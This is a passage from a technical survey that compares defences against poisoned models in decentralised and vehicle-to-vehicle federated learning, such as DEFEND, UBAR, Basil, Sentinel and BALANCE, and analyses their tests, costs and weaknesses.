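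The rejection figures are weaker still. DOTFL kept out 24.7% of malicious contributions on CIFAR-10, 32.0% on CIFAR-100 and 35.1% on MNIST, so it merged roughly 65% to 75% of them. These figures overstate how well the check works, because they include models that never arrived. Direct exchange, which rejects nothing, lost 11% to 13% of malicious contributions to failed transfers. If DOTFL lost the same share, its check caught only 16% to 26% of the malicious models that arrived. Pacheco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DOTFL rejects most malicious vehicles.

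Much of the accuracy gain therefore probably comes from something other than catching attackers. DOTFL merges models trained on similar data, which would help even if every vehicle were honest, and Pacheco and colleagues attribute part of the gain to frequent exchanges.

### Turning wet roads into dry ones

A car that recognises a flooded or icy road from its camera images can slow down before reaching it. *DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) studies targeted label flipping, an attack on road-condition classifiers in which malicious vehicles relabel every training image of one source class as a chosen target class. In the experiments, they relabelled "water" as "dry", "gravel" as "asphalt" and "severely uneven" as "smooth".

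A car that classifies a dry road as flooded slows down unnecessarily, but one that classifies a flooded road as dry may crash. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. A follow-up paper, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), proposes a safety-weighted accuracy, in which an error between classes i and j on a scale of increasing danger counts (e/2)^|i − j| times. Mistaking wet for dry, one step apart, counts 1.36 times, and mistaking ice for dry, five steps apart, counts 4.64 times. However, the formula ignores the direction of the error, so mistaking dry for ice also counts 4.64 times.

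### How DEFEND finds and excludes attackers

DEFEND exploits the structure of the network's last layer, which has one output neuron per class. The parameters attached to a neuron turn the features that earlier layers have found into a score for its class. An attacker who relabels water as dry pushes the parameters of those two neurons in directions that honest training opposes. In each round, a trusted server sends the current model to 20 of 100 vehicles and checks what they return:

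1. For every returned model and output neuron, it calculates the size of the parameter change since the start of the round (the square root of the sum of squared changes).
2. It adds up the sizes across vehicles and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the probable source and target.
3. It fits a Gaussian mixture, here two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, to the changes at those two neurons and assigns each model to the likelier cloud.
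4. It discards the models in the denser cloud, because attackers with the same goal produce similar changes, and averages the rest with equal weights.
5. It tests the new shared model and returns to the previous one if performance on the source class has fallen too far.
6. It updates each vehicle's rating, which starts at 0.80, rises by 0.05 for an accepted model, up to a maximum of 1, and falls by 0.20 for a rejected one. A vehicle whose rating reaches zero is out for good.

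An attacker whose models the server always rejects is therefore excluded after four appearances, or about 20 of the 60 rounds, since each vehicle takes part in about one round in five. Four accepted models offset one rejected model, so an attacker who poisons only every fifth model can stay indefinitely. Likewise, an honest vehicle moves towards exclusion if the server wrongly rejects more than a fifth of its models.

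DEFEND can reject honest models, because step 3 looks for two clouds even when no one is attacking. In a round without attackers, the server would usually discard a group of honest models and lower their senders' ratings. Liu and Papadimitratos don't report a run of DEFEND without attackers, which would have measured this effect.

### Results

Liu and Papadimitratos tested three network designs on three tasks (friction, material and unevenness), using photographs from vehicle-mounted cameras. Thirty of the 100 vehicles were malicious, and the data were moderately non-IID (α = 1). The table shows averages over the nine combinations of design and task. Source recall is the share of source-class images that the model classifies correctly. This attack uses no trigger, so the attack success rate is the share of source-class images that the model assigns to the target class.

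| Method | Overall accuracy | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 80% | 77% | 5% |
| Plain average | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| Krum | 64% | 35% | 35% |
| Median | 73% | 48% | 28% |
| FLARE | 76% | 59% | 19% |
| DEFEND | 77% | 80% | 5% |

Krum did worse than undefended averaging on accuracy and source recall. FLARE, an earlier defence by the same authors that also clusters models, stopped only part of the attack. DEFEND reduced attack success to the attack-free level and remained mostly effective when half the vehicles were malicious. In that case, attack success for one network design, EfficientNet-B1, reached 7% on friction, 10% on unevenness and 20% on material, compared with 57% to 73% for undefended averaging.

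The claim that DEFEND restores attack-free performance has one clear exception. With DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer network, overall accuracy on road materials was 65.6%, compared with 80.3% without an attack. Source recall was still 82%, so the losses were in other classes.

Liu and Papadimitratos don't mention a separate set of images for the validation in step 5. If the server validated on the same images used for the final scores, it would have kept the rounds that happened to do well on the reported measures, which could help explain why source recall ended up above the attack-free level.

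In the *FedTrident* paper, Liu and Papadimitratos list three weaknesses of DEFEND: it ignores the direction of parameter changes, adjusts ratings in fixed steps, and leaves earlier damage in the shared model. FedTrident still runs its check at a server, but it adds a measure of direction and a penalty that grows with each consecutive detection, so three in a row are enough to exclude a vehicle. It then estimates that vehicle's past contributions and subtracts the estimate from the shared model.

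### If each vehicle had to run DEFEND

Without a server, each vehicle would have to apply the check to the few models it receives, and step 4 would often fail. If a vehicle receives five models and each has a 30% chance of being malicious, there is a 53% chance that at most one is malicious. A single poisoned model can't form a dense group, so the denser cloud would probably contain honest models, and the vehicle would discard them and keep the attacker's. If a server draws 20 models, the chance that at most one is malicious is below 1%.

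Step 1 would also need to change. The server has the model that every vehicle started from, but in decentralised training each neighbour starts from its own. A receiver could measure the difference from its own model instead, though the result would combine the effects of one round's training with every earlier difference between the two vehicles' models.

Validation needs labelled images of the source class, and a car in a warm region may have no images of ice. It also takes time. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suited to vehicles, Liu and Papadimitratos measured 10 milliseconds per image for the ResNet-18 network and 51 for DenseNet-121. At those speeds, testing one received model on 500 images, one after another, takes 5 to 25 seconds. Comparing a few output layers takes very little computation.

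### Short contacts and incomplete models

*CULypso* (2026) explains that how long two vehicles stay in range depends on their relative speed. With a radio range of 100 m, two cars passing in opposite directions at 50 km/h stay in range for about 7 seconds. If they travel the same way at 50 and 45 km/h, they stay in range for more than two minutes.

Seven seconds may be too short to send a model such as ResNet-18, which takes up about 43 megabytes. In *Operating Regimes of Decentralized Learning Under Mobility and Bandwidth Constraints*, Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) assume that models can use half of a link's nominal speed, or 25 megabits per second for LTE, a mobile-phone standard, and 300 for Wi-Fi 4. At those speeds, sending ResNet-18 would take about 14 seconds over LTE and just over one second over Wi-Fi. They also assume that simultaneous transfers share the link, so ten at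 once would take 11 seconds over Wi-Fi.

Sabella and colleagues simulated 50 nodes moving at walking speed, with contacts of about 4 seconds and a much smaller image classifier. Nodes that never communicated levelled off at about 30% accuracy, while nodes that could all exchange models instantly reached up to 70%. When each pair met about every 25 seconds, incomplete transfers did little harm because nodes merged whichever layers had arrived. When pairs met at most once, learning was slow even if nodes received nearly complete models. Over LTE, meeting every 100 seconds worked better than meeting every 25, because the shorter interval caused too many simultaneous transfers and congested the links.

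All of these nodes were honest. Incomplete models would be a serious problem for a neighbour check. Sabella and colleagues' nodes send the output layer last by default, so if contact breaks mid-transfer, the receiver lacks the layer that DEFEND inspects. A behavioural check also can't run an incomplete network. The receiver could replace the missing layers with its own, but it would then be testing a mix of two models. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately cutting the transfer short. Sending the output layer first would help DEFEND, and it also improved learning in Sabella and colleagues' most congested LTE runs.

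Requiring complete models also leaves a vehicle with fewer models to learn from and compare when bandwidth is low. In *FedPGT* (2026), all the vehicular training schemes performed about equally well with 30 MHz of bandwidth. At 10 MHz, those that needed complete updates, including one that used vehicle-to-vehicle links, performed much worse because fewer updates arrived in each round.

### Changing neighbours and changing names

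Demir and colleagues measured the damage attackers can do in a vehicle network where links change over time and every vehicle merges all the models it receives. They planted a backdoor in the training data of some of the 94 vehicles. With ten vehicles attacked, the average attack success rate across the network barely exceeded 20%, and it took 70 vehicles to reach 90%. Averaging with many other models therefore diluted the influence of a few attackers. Label flipping needed more poisoned data to do similar damage. The network missed 85% of malicious messages when the 70 best-connected vehicles had all their malicious messages relabelled as benign, while the backdoor reached 90% success by altering only 10% to 20% of each attacked vehicle's training data.

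Movement also makes attackers harder to identify. Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, note that short-lived links make it difficult to build a record of a node's behaviour. HaghighiFard and Coleri (2025), in *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, write that attackers also get repeated chances as vehicles keep joining and leaving groups. In their method, one vehicle in each group, the cluster head, checks the size and direction of the others' updates and scores the senders on past accuracy, participation and anomalies. In simulations, training converged up to 17% faster than with simpler checks. However, the head changes as traffic moves, and a central network node still combines the groups' results.

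Vehicles can also agree on each update by voting. *Dynamic-PBFT* (Xia, Zhao and Vinel, 2025) adapts a standard voting protocol to let vehicles join and leave. In a simulated network of 15 vehicles, raising the malicious share to 30% cut the rate of completed updates from 3.8 to 2.1 per time unit. In a separate comparison, the adapted protocol was slower than the standard version, completing 2.7 updates per time unit instead of 6.6, mostly because of the extra work of managing arrivals and departures. The "models" were lists of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the check only rejected values outside that range, so the experiment measures the protocol's speed but not its ability to catch a realistic attack.

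Privacy protection makes it even harder to keep records. Vehicles sign their messages with pseudonym certificates so that nobody can follow a car by its radio messages. Liu and Papadimitratos describe these certificates as lasting minutes or hours and being unlinkable to one another. A valid certificate shows that the sender is enrolled in the system, but Medam (2026) stresses in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that it doesn't show that the content is true.

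DEFEND's ratings work because the server can link a vehicle's contributions across the rounds of one training run. An ordinary neighbour can't do this, so if each vehicle kept its own ratings, an attacker with three rejections could change certificates and start again at 0.80. The authority that issues the certificates can trace and revoke them, but relying on it brings back a central party. An attacker could escape penalties on a shared ledger in the same way, unless the ledger could connect a vehicle's old and new certificates. DOTFL's check keeps no ratings, so changing certificates doesn't weaken it, but an attacker whose model it discards can try again at the next encounter.

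## Checking distance first and then loss: UBAR

DOTFL and DEFEND evaluate each received model by its parameters alone. UBAR (Uniform Byzantine-resilient Aggregation Rule), designed by Guo and colleagues, also tests how well the models perform. A node first shortlists the neighbours whose parameters are closest to its own, then runs their models on its own training data. It scores each model by its loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels, so lower is better.

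### Loss checks on a server

The idea of testing models before merging them comes from systems with a server. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed Zeno in 2019, in which the server uses its own validation data to score each participant's update. Fang, Cao and colleagues proposed two similar rules in 2020. According to *Sentinel* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023), the server removes a preset number of models before averaging, choosing those that most affect either the loss or the error rate on its validation data.

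All of these rules require a server with clean, labelled data. Guo and colleagues object that a server may have none, and Feng and colleagues add that collecting some could defeat federated learning's purpose of protecting privacy. Removing a preset number of models has the same drawback as WeiDetect's fixed quota, since the server discards that many even when every participant is honest.

A recent server-based method avoids the preset number. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), a trusted server clusters the models' losses around two averages and merges only the models in the low-loss group. The method needs only two honest participants, the server and one client, and doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

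However, one extreme loss can distort the grouping. If two honest models have losses of 0.4 and 0.5, and two malicious ones have losses of 2.0 and 2.1, the server separates them correctly. But if a third attacker sends a useless model with a loss of 500, that model forms the high-loss group by itself, and the server merges the other four, including the two malicious ones.

### How UBAR selects models

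In a decentralised network every node already has labelled data, because it trains on them. UBAR reuses these data for testing, so nobody has to supply a separate validation set. In each round, node i draws a random batch of its training examples, calculates its own model's loss lᵢ on them, and receives a model xⱼ from each neighbour j. It then selects models in two stages:

1. It measures the distance ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ to each received model, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their parameters. It keeps the fraction ρ of neighbours with the smallest distances.
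2. It runs each shortlisted model on the batch and keeps those with lⱼ ≤ lᵢ. If none qualifies, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The node averages the models it has kept. Calling this average Rᵢ, its new model is

xᵢ′ = αxᵢ + (1 − α)Rᵢ − λgᵢ

where α is the weight the node gives its own model, gᵢ is the gradient of its loss on the batch, and λ is the size of the training step. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the node's own model and the selected models have equal influence.

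Suppose a node has six neighbours, a loss of 0.50 and ρ = 0.5:

| Neighbour | Distance | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.48 | merged |
| B | 1.2 | 0.70 | shortlisted, then rejected for its loss |
| C | 1.5 | 0.45 | merged |
| D | 2.0 | 0.40 | rejected for its distance |
| E | 3.0 | 0.60 | rejected for its distance |
| F | 9.0 | 5.00 | rejected for its distance |

The node merges A and C, each with a weight of 0.25. It never runs D, which has the lowest loss. If the node had run all six models, it would have merged A, C and D and still rejected F. In this case the distance stage saves computing time but leads to a worse selection.

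The distance stage also improves security by limiting how far the node's parameters can move in one round. A model with a low loss on a single batch can still be harmful, and a distant model would change the parameters more than a close one. The loss stage filters out models that are close to the node's own but predict badly.

The loss threshold is strict for honest neighbours. If a neighbour's model is exactly as good as the node's own, random variation between batches will make the neighbour's loss higher about half the time. With five equally good models on the shortlist, the node's own loss will be the lowest in about one round in six, and the node will then merge only the best of the five. The node's own model may also have an advantage because it has trained on the same examples in earlier rounds. These false rejections slow learning but do no lasting harm, since UBAR keeps no record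 of them and the neighbour can be accepted in the next round.

### Tests with up to half the nodes malicious

Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in a simulated network. They connected 30 honest nodes at random, with a 40% chance of a link between any two, and then added malicious nodes at random until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Every honest node used ρ = 0.4. They recorded the accuracy of the worst honest node, which is a demanding measure because a good average could hide a few ruined models.

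They compared UBAR with Krum, the median, Bulyan (which combines Krum with a median-like step) and BRIDGE, a trimmed mean for decentralised networks. They used three attacks:

- **Gaussian:** malicious nodes sent random numbers. Only UBAR produced a good model on both datasets at every malicious share. Krum failed when half the nodes were malicious.
- **Bit-flip:** malicious nodes reversed the signs of their parameters. UBAR performed as well as plain averaging did without attackers. All the other methods failed at 50%, and the median already failed on CIFAR-10 at 30%.
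- **Mhamdi:** malicious nodes collected the honest models and designed their own to look similar while still disrupting training. UBAR succeeded in every case. All the others failed at 50%, and the median and BRIDGE failed on CIFAR-10 even at 10%.

The last attack is the most informative because it was designed to defeat distance checks. UBAR's success against it suggests that the loss stage adds protection. But Guo and colleagues don't test the two stages separately or describe changing the attack to get past the loss stage.

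UBAR also did slightly better than plain averaging when there were no attackers. The group attributes this to UBAR's selection of models, because a plain average includes honest but poor models. As with MA-CIDS, some of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding weak models rather than malicious ones.

All three attacks alter the transmitted parameters. The experiments include no label flipping or backdoors. A backdoored model could pass both stages if the attacker kept its parameters close to the victim's.

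The random placement of attackers may have made UBAR's tests easier, as Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) point out in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*. To measure how much placement matters under plain averaging, they simulated 50 nodes, five of them malicious, and chose the attackers' positions by calculating how much influence would reach honest nodes over 30 rounds. In a network with a dense core and a sparse edge, a backdoor reached an average success rate of 17% from random positions and 61% from chosen ones. The difference was much smaller in more uniform networks, such as one made of evenly linked groups, where the rates were 41% and 45%. UBAR's test network was fairly uniform and densely connected, so placement probably mattered less there than in a network with a few hubs.

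### The cost of running received models

Guo and colleagues timed one round on CIFAR-10 with 30 nodes. Training on one batch took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds under every method, but the time for checking and merging varied widely:

| Method | Checking and merging |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 s |
| Median | 0.26 s |
| BRIDGE | 0.43 s |
| UBAR | 0.55 s |
| Krum | 4.36 s |
| Bulyan | 16.22 s |

UBAR was about 8 times faster than Krum and 30 times faster than Bulyan, because it compares each received model only with the node's own. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. Krum and Bulyan compare all the received models with one another, so their computation grows with the square of that number.

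A complete round with UBAR took 0.59 seconds, about six times as long as with plain averaging, which has no defence. UBAR seems to have spent most of this time handling parameters rather than running models. Each node had about 12 neighbours, so its shortlist contained about five models. Running a model on a batch takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step, which also has to calculate gradients, so testing five should take less computation than two training steps. BRIDGE, which handles parameters but runs no models, still took 0.43 seconds.

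How much computation testing adds, relative to training, depends on how often nodes exchange models. UBAR's nodes do so after every batch. If a node trained on 20 batches between exchanges and then ran 12 received models on one batch each, testing would add about 20% to its computation. Testing on more examples gives a more reliable score but takes longer. At the speeds that Liu and Papadimitratos measured on a small vehicle computer, running 12 models on 500 images each would take one to five minutes. Running only a shortlist of five would take 25 seconds to about two minutes.

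For large models, downloading can take far longer than checking. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, calculate that a node with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 gigabytes per round. At 50 megabits per second, the download takes more than three hours, while comparing all the distances took 25 seconds. UBAR needs every complete model before it can make its shortlist, so with ρ = 0.4 it downloads all the models and then discards 60% of them without running them.

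Rangwala and colleagues propose that neighbours first send short numerical summaries of their models. These summaries roughly preserve the distances between models, so the node can run its distance check on them and download only the models that pass. The researchers tested this with two distance checks other than UBAR's, but UBAR could choose its shortlist the same way.

### Can UBAR tolerate any number of malicious nodes?

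Guo and colleagues write that UBAR guarantees a correct model for every honest node, however many nodes are malicious. They don't prove this, and their experiments only go up to half the nodes being malicious. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, list UBAR as having no convergence theory, meaning no proof that training settles on a good model. Rangwala and colleagues also say it has no such guarantee.

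The claim also depends on three assumptions. One is that every node's data are IID, since otherwise an honest neighbour's model can also have a high loss.

UBAR also requires the honest nodes to be connected, meaning that any two are linked by a path through other honest nodes. A node surrounded entirely by attackers has no honest model to select, and UBAR's fallback rule makes it merge an attacker's model. If attackers separate the honest nodes into two groups, neither group can learn from the other. Every decentralised defence has this limitation.

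The third assumption is that each node knows roughly what share of its neighbours are honest, because it should base ρ on that share. (The published algorithm takes this information as an input, although Rangwala and colleagues state that UBAR doesn't need it.) Guo and colleagues expect nodes to assess the threat before training begins, and leave estimating ρ to future work. In their own tests, ρ was 0.4 while the honest share of the network was 50% to 90%, so the setting was always more cautious than necessary. They don't report what happens when a node overestimates the honest share.

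A node that cannot estimate ρ is supposed to assume it has only one honest neighbour and set ρ to 1 divided by its number of neighbours. This disables the loss test, because the shortlist then contains only the nearest model. The node merges that model if its loss is low enough. Otherwise, the fallback rule selects the best model on the shortlist, which is the same one. An attacker therefore only needs to have the nearest model to get half the weight in every round, whatever that model's loss.

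A malicious neighbour can easily make its model the nearest, because nodes broadcast their models to their neighbours. It can wait for the victim's model, change it slightly and send it back. With a larger ρ, several attackers can do this together and fill the shortlist. In the example above, adding three attackers at distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would give the node nine neighbours. With ρ = 0.5, rounded down to four places, the shortlist would contain the three attackers and only one honest model, A. If the node lowered ρ to a third as a precaution, it would shortlist only the attackers.

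The damage in any one round is limited, since with α = 0.5 a model at a distance of 0.9 can move the node by at most 0.45. But attackers can push in the same direction round after round, and honest training may not fully correct the drift. In the tests with 50% malicious nodes, a typical honest node had more than enough malicious neighbours to fill its shortlist, but random and sign-reversed models are too far away to do so, and the Mhamdi attack's models are designed to resemble the honest models in general rather than one victim's model. The experiments therefore don't show whether UBAR would withstand this strategy.

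### Basil: passing models round a ring

Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, drop the distance stage and rely on loss alone. They also change how training is organised. Instead of all training at once, nodes take turns around a ring:

1. At the start, the nodes agree on a random order.
2. When a node's turn comes, it has the latest models from the S nodes before it. It runs all of them on a batch of its own data and picks the one with the lowest loss.
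3. It trains that model on the same batch and sends the result to the next S nodes.

If there are b malicious nodes, S = b + 1 guarantees that every node receives at least one honest model. With 33 malicious nodes among 100, each node would have to store and run 34 models. A smaller S is usually enough, because the method fails only if S malicious nodes happen to be next to each other. Elkordy and colleagues bound the chance of this, for N nodes, by

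N × (b/N) × ((b − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((b − S + 1)/(N − S + 1))

The product of fractions is the chance that S particular nodes are all malicious, and the factor N covers every place on the ring where such a run could start. With S = 10, the bound is about 0.05%. The calculation assumes that malicious nodes can't influence the order or create extra identities. Extra identities could be hard to prevent in a vehicle network, where a node might hold several pseudonym certificates.

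Unlike UBAR, Basil has a convergence proof, but it covers only IID data and convex losses, which are simpler than the losses of neural networks. The proof also assumes that every malicious model has a higher expected loss than every honest one, which may not be true of a backdoored model. An attacker could train its model for longer to give it the lowest loss. In Basil, the next node would then adopt that model entirely, whereas a UBAR node with α = 0.5 gives its neighbours' models a combined weight of one half.

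Elkordy and colleagues compared Basil with UBAR on CIFAR-10, using 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious. With IID data, Basil's accuracy was up to about 16 percentage points higher, and it reached UBAR's best accuracy in about 100 rounds, while UBAR took about 500. But the gap is due to Basil's ring at least as much as to how it checks models, because Basil also learned much faster when there were no attackers. A model can accumulate training from many nodes in one trip round the ring, whereas in an ordinary network each node's contribution travels only one link per round. Without attackers, a ring with no checks did better still, because Basil sometimes picks an older model and loses the training done since.

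The results were very different with non-IID data, which the group created by sorting the images by class before dividing them, so that each node had only one class. Both UBAR and Basil failed completely when malicious nodes sent random or sign-flipped parameters, and UBAR failed even without attackers. Elkordy and colleagues explain that a node may find every neighbour's loss higher than its own and end up with only its own model. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, the node would still merge the best shortlisted model, so the re-test may have used a slightly different version of UBAR. In either version, a node with only one class would prefer models that are good at that class, and performance on one class is a poor guide to general quality.

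To make Basil work on such data, Elkordy and colleagues had every node anonymously share 5% of its images before training. Basil then resisted both attacks and reached about 50% accuracy in 500 rounds, while UBAR's accuracy stayed low even with the same sharing. This sharing is a larger concession than 5% suggests, because each node contributes only 25 of its 500 images but the shared pool contains 2,500, five times as many as any node started with. Hospitals could not share patient records like this. Malicious nodes could also put mislabelled images in the pool, and Elkordy and colleagues claim protection in this setting only against faulty hardware and software.

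Taking turns is also slow when there are many nodes. A variant called Basil+ runs several rings in parallel and combines their results at intervals. Each node must still be able to send its model to the next S nodes in the ring, which is realistic over the internet but not for vehicles that can reach only other vehicles within radio range.

### Sentinel: weighting models by their past losses

Feng and colleagues keep UBAR's order of a cheap parameter check followed by a loss check, but they change both and add a third step. Sentinel works as follows:

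1. The node calculates the cosine similarity between its own model and each received one, layer by layer, and averages the results. Cosine similarity compares direction and ignores size. It is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The node discards any model below a fixed threshold.
2. It runs the remaining models on a small set of its own validation examples. It averages each neighbour's losses over all rounds so far, compares this with its own average loss, and converts the difference into a weight.
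3. It limits the size of each model, using its own model's size as the reference, and takes the weighted average.

Because the threshold is fixed, the node doesn't have to estimate how many neighbours are honest. It can accept all of them when nobody is attacking, and it can reject even the nearest model if that looks suspicious. Step 1 removes a sign-reversed model, which has a similarity of −1. Scaling a model up doesn't change its direction, so the scaled model passes step 1, but step 3 limits its size.

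Averaging past losses makes the weights more stable, because one unlucky batch has less effect, but it also lets a neighbour's good record mask a bad model. If an attacker behaves honestly for 19 rounds with a loss of 0.5 and then sends a bad model with a loss of 2.5, its average rises only to 0.6. Guo and colleagues raised this objection to history-based defences in general, since an attacker can behave honestly until the last few rounds. In Sentinel, a node also doesn't measure the loss of models it discards in step 1, so the attacker's most obvious attempts never raise its average loss in step 2.

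Feng and colleagues tested Sentinel on three image datasets, one text dataset and one tabular dataset. They report that it protected against both targeted and untargeted attacks better than earlier defences when the data were IID. Sentinel and the other defences all performed worse on non-IID data, which Feng and colleagues attribute to excessive filtering.

In a later test, Sentinel gave little protection when nodes received only parts of models. For the bachelor's thesis *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, Donev (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 in a network where each node had three neighbours and sent a different third of its parameters to each. This protects privacy because no neighbour sees a complete model. When 18.75% of the nodes were malicious, Sentinel failed to stop either a backdoor or label flipping, though it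 didn't reduce average accuracy. Norm clipping, which limits the size of each update, weakened the attacks but lowered final accuracy.

Donev's result is relevant to the interrupted transfers that are common between moving vehicles, though it provides little evidence about how Sentinel handles complete models. If a receiver fills the gaps in an incomplete model with its own parameters, a poisoned part will probably look less harmful than it is.

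## Accepting only models close to one's own: BALANCE

In UBAR, a node shortlists a fixed share of its neighbours, choosing those whose models are closest to its own, so attackers who send very close models can crowd out honest nodes. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, replaced the fixed share with a distance limit that shrinks during training. In their system, BALANCE, a node accepts every model within the limit and ignores the rest. It doesn't need to know how many of its neighbours are malicious, and it needs no labelled test data because it doesn't run the received models.

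### The acceptance rule

In round t, node i trains its model wᵢ and receives wⱼ from neighbour j. It accepts wⱼ if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ × exp(−κλ(t)) × ‖wᵢ‖

- ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the two models, measured as in UBAR.
- ‖wᵢ‖ is the size of the node's own model, the square root of the sum of its squared parameters.
- γ sets the limit at the start of training, as a fraction of that size.
- λ(t) measures progress. The group uses t/T, where T is the total number of rounds, so it rises from 0 to 1.
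- κ controls how fast the limit shrinks.

With the group's settings of γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, the limit falls from 30% of the model's size to 11%. It shrinks because honest models become more alike as training settles, so a distance that is normal early on is suspicious later. The node then averages the accepted models and merges the result with its own:

wᵢ′ = αwᵢ + (1 − α) × (average of accepted models)

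Fang and colleagues set α to 0.5. The formula is undefined when no neighbour's model is accepted, and a sensible implementation would then keep the node's own model.

Suppose a node's model has two parameters, (6, 8), so its size is 10. Its only neighbour sends (7.6, 6.8), which is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 away. Training lasts 2,000 rounds, and we can compare what happens if the same two models meet early and late:

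| Round | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 × e^(−0.05) × 10 = 2.85 | accepted, and the node moves to (6.8, 7.4) |
| 1,800 | 0.3 × e^(−0.9) × 10 = 1.22 | refused, and the node stays at (6, 8) |

This distance reflects differences in both size and direction. A sign-reversed model is always rejected because its distance is twice the size of the node's own model. An accepted model can differ in direction by at most 17 degrees at the 30% limit and 6 degrees at the 11% limit. An attacker can still pass by sending a slightly altered copy of the victim's model, but in BALANCE this doesn't cause any honest neighbour's model to be rejected.

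### What the convergence theorem promises

Fang and colleagues prove a guarantee for strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum. After T rounds, the expected loss of any honest node's model exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

(1 − μη)^T × (initial excess) + 2Lηδ²/μ + 2γρψ(1 − α)/(μη)

Here η is the size of the training step, μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, and δ² is the variance of the gradients that nodes calculate from random batches. The largest possible sizes of a gradient and an honest model are ρ and ψ, respectively.

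The first term shrinks to zero as fast as it would without attackers. The second comes from random batches. The third is the most that accepted models can add, and it never disappears, so the theorem guarantees only a model near the best one. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, a similar theorem guarantees only that gradients become small on average, which can also be true of a poor model.

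Both theorems assume IID data, bounded gradients and model sizes, a small enough η and γ, and a network in which the honest nodes remain connected without the malicious ones. Neither theorem sets a maximum share of malicious nodes, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which every accepted model shifts the result in the most harmful direction.

For the same reason, the theorem does not show that cooperation helps, so the case for BALANCE depends on its experiments. If a node sets α to 1 and trains alone, the third term vanishes and the guarantee improves. The third term can also be too large to be informative. With the group's settings for its synthetic data (η = 0.0006), it equals 500ρψ/μ, while the assumptions alone keep the excess loss below ρ²/(2μ). The theorem therefore adds information only if ρ is more than 1,000 times ψ.

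### Results against UBAR

Fang and colleagues used five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, CelebA's face photographs, movement data from 30 people's phones, and synthetic data for linear regression. They simulated 20 nodes with ten neighbours each, except for the phone data, where they simulated 30 nodes with 15 neighbours each. They made 20% of the nodes malicious. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about 80% of a node's examples came from one class.

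The attacks included the Gaussian attack from UBAR's tests, a label-flipping attack that labelled 3s as 5s on MNIST, and a feature attack that replaced the training inputs with random numbers. The Trim attack pushes the merged model as far as possible from its correct value. The adaptive attacker knows BALANCE's rule and all the honest models, and slightly changes honest models to get past the check.

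The table shows the error rate of the worst honest node on MNIST, averaged over ten runs. Guessing gives 90%, and nodes that trained alone reached 29%.

| Attack | Plain average | Median | UBAR | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Label flipping | 10% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Feature | 90% | 45% | 90% | 11% |
| Gaussian | 90% | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Trim | 91% | 63% | 14% | 11% |
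| Backdoor | 90% | 66% | 15% | 11% |
| Adaptive | 90% | 66% | 14% | 11% |

UBAR withstood every attack except the feature attack, where it failed even though the researchers gave it the true share of malicious neighbours. They don't explain this failure, which also occurred on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA but not on the phone data. Under the other attacks, BALANCE's error on MNIST was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than UBAR's. The gap was just as large without attackers, probably because BALANCE rejects fewer honest models. When nodes had only three classes each, UBAR's error without attackers rose to 42%, while BALANCE's stayed at 10% and reached 14% under attack.

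BALANCE also worked with unreliable links. When each node had a 20% chance of dropping out of any round, its error was 11% to 12%, while UBAR failed under the feature, Gaussian and adaptive attacks. The group reports that BALANCE withstood the adaptive attack even with 80% of nodes malicious.

The shrinking limit contributed little to these results. With a constant limit of 30%, errors were between 10% and 12%, except under the adaptive attack, where they reached 14%. This may be because late attacks do less damage. In a separate test using the median, the Trim attack caused an error of 55% when it ran only in the first half of training and 38% when it ran only in the second.

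Two of the results need caution. BALANCE limited the backdoor's success rate to 1% on MNIST, but the attackers had multiplied their models by 20 to dominate the average. The distance between these models and the receiver's own was about 19 times the size of the receiver's model, which made them easy to detect. Fang and colleagues also report errors of only 10% to 11% when nodes started from different random models. Two independent random models of equal size are typically about 1.4 times that size apart, far outside the 30% limit, so nodes should have rejected one another and trained alone. The starting models were probably more alike.

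BALANCE calculates only one distance per neighbour. However, Rangwala and colleagues note that, as with UBAR, a node must first download every neighbour's full model.

### Limiting a model's influence instead of rejecting it

A node can also keep a distant model but reduce its pull. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, do this with a method they first called self-centred clipping:

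xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ))

The sum includes node i itself. The clip function leaves the difference xⱼ − xᵢ unchanged if its length is at most τᵢ. Otherwise it shortens the difference to length τᵢ and keeps its direction.

Suppose a node holds the single value 10, both methods use a limit of 3, and a neighbour sends 18:

```
    7           10          13                  18
----[-----------o-----------]-------------------x---
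    limit       own         limit               received
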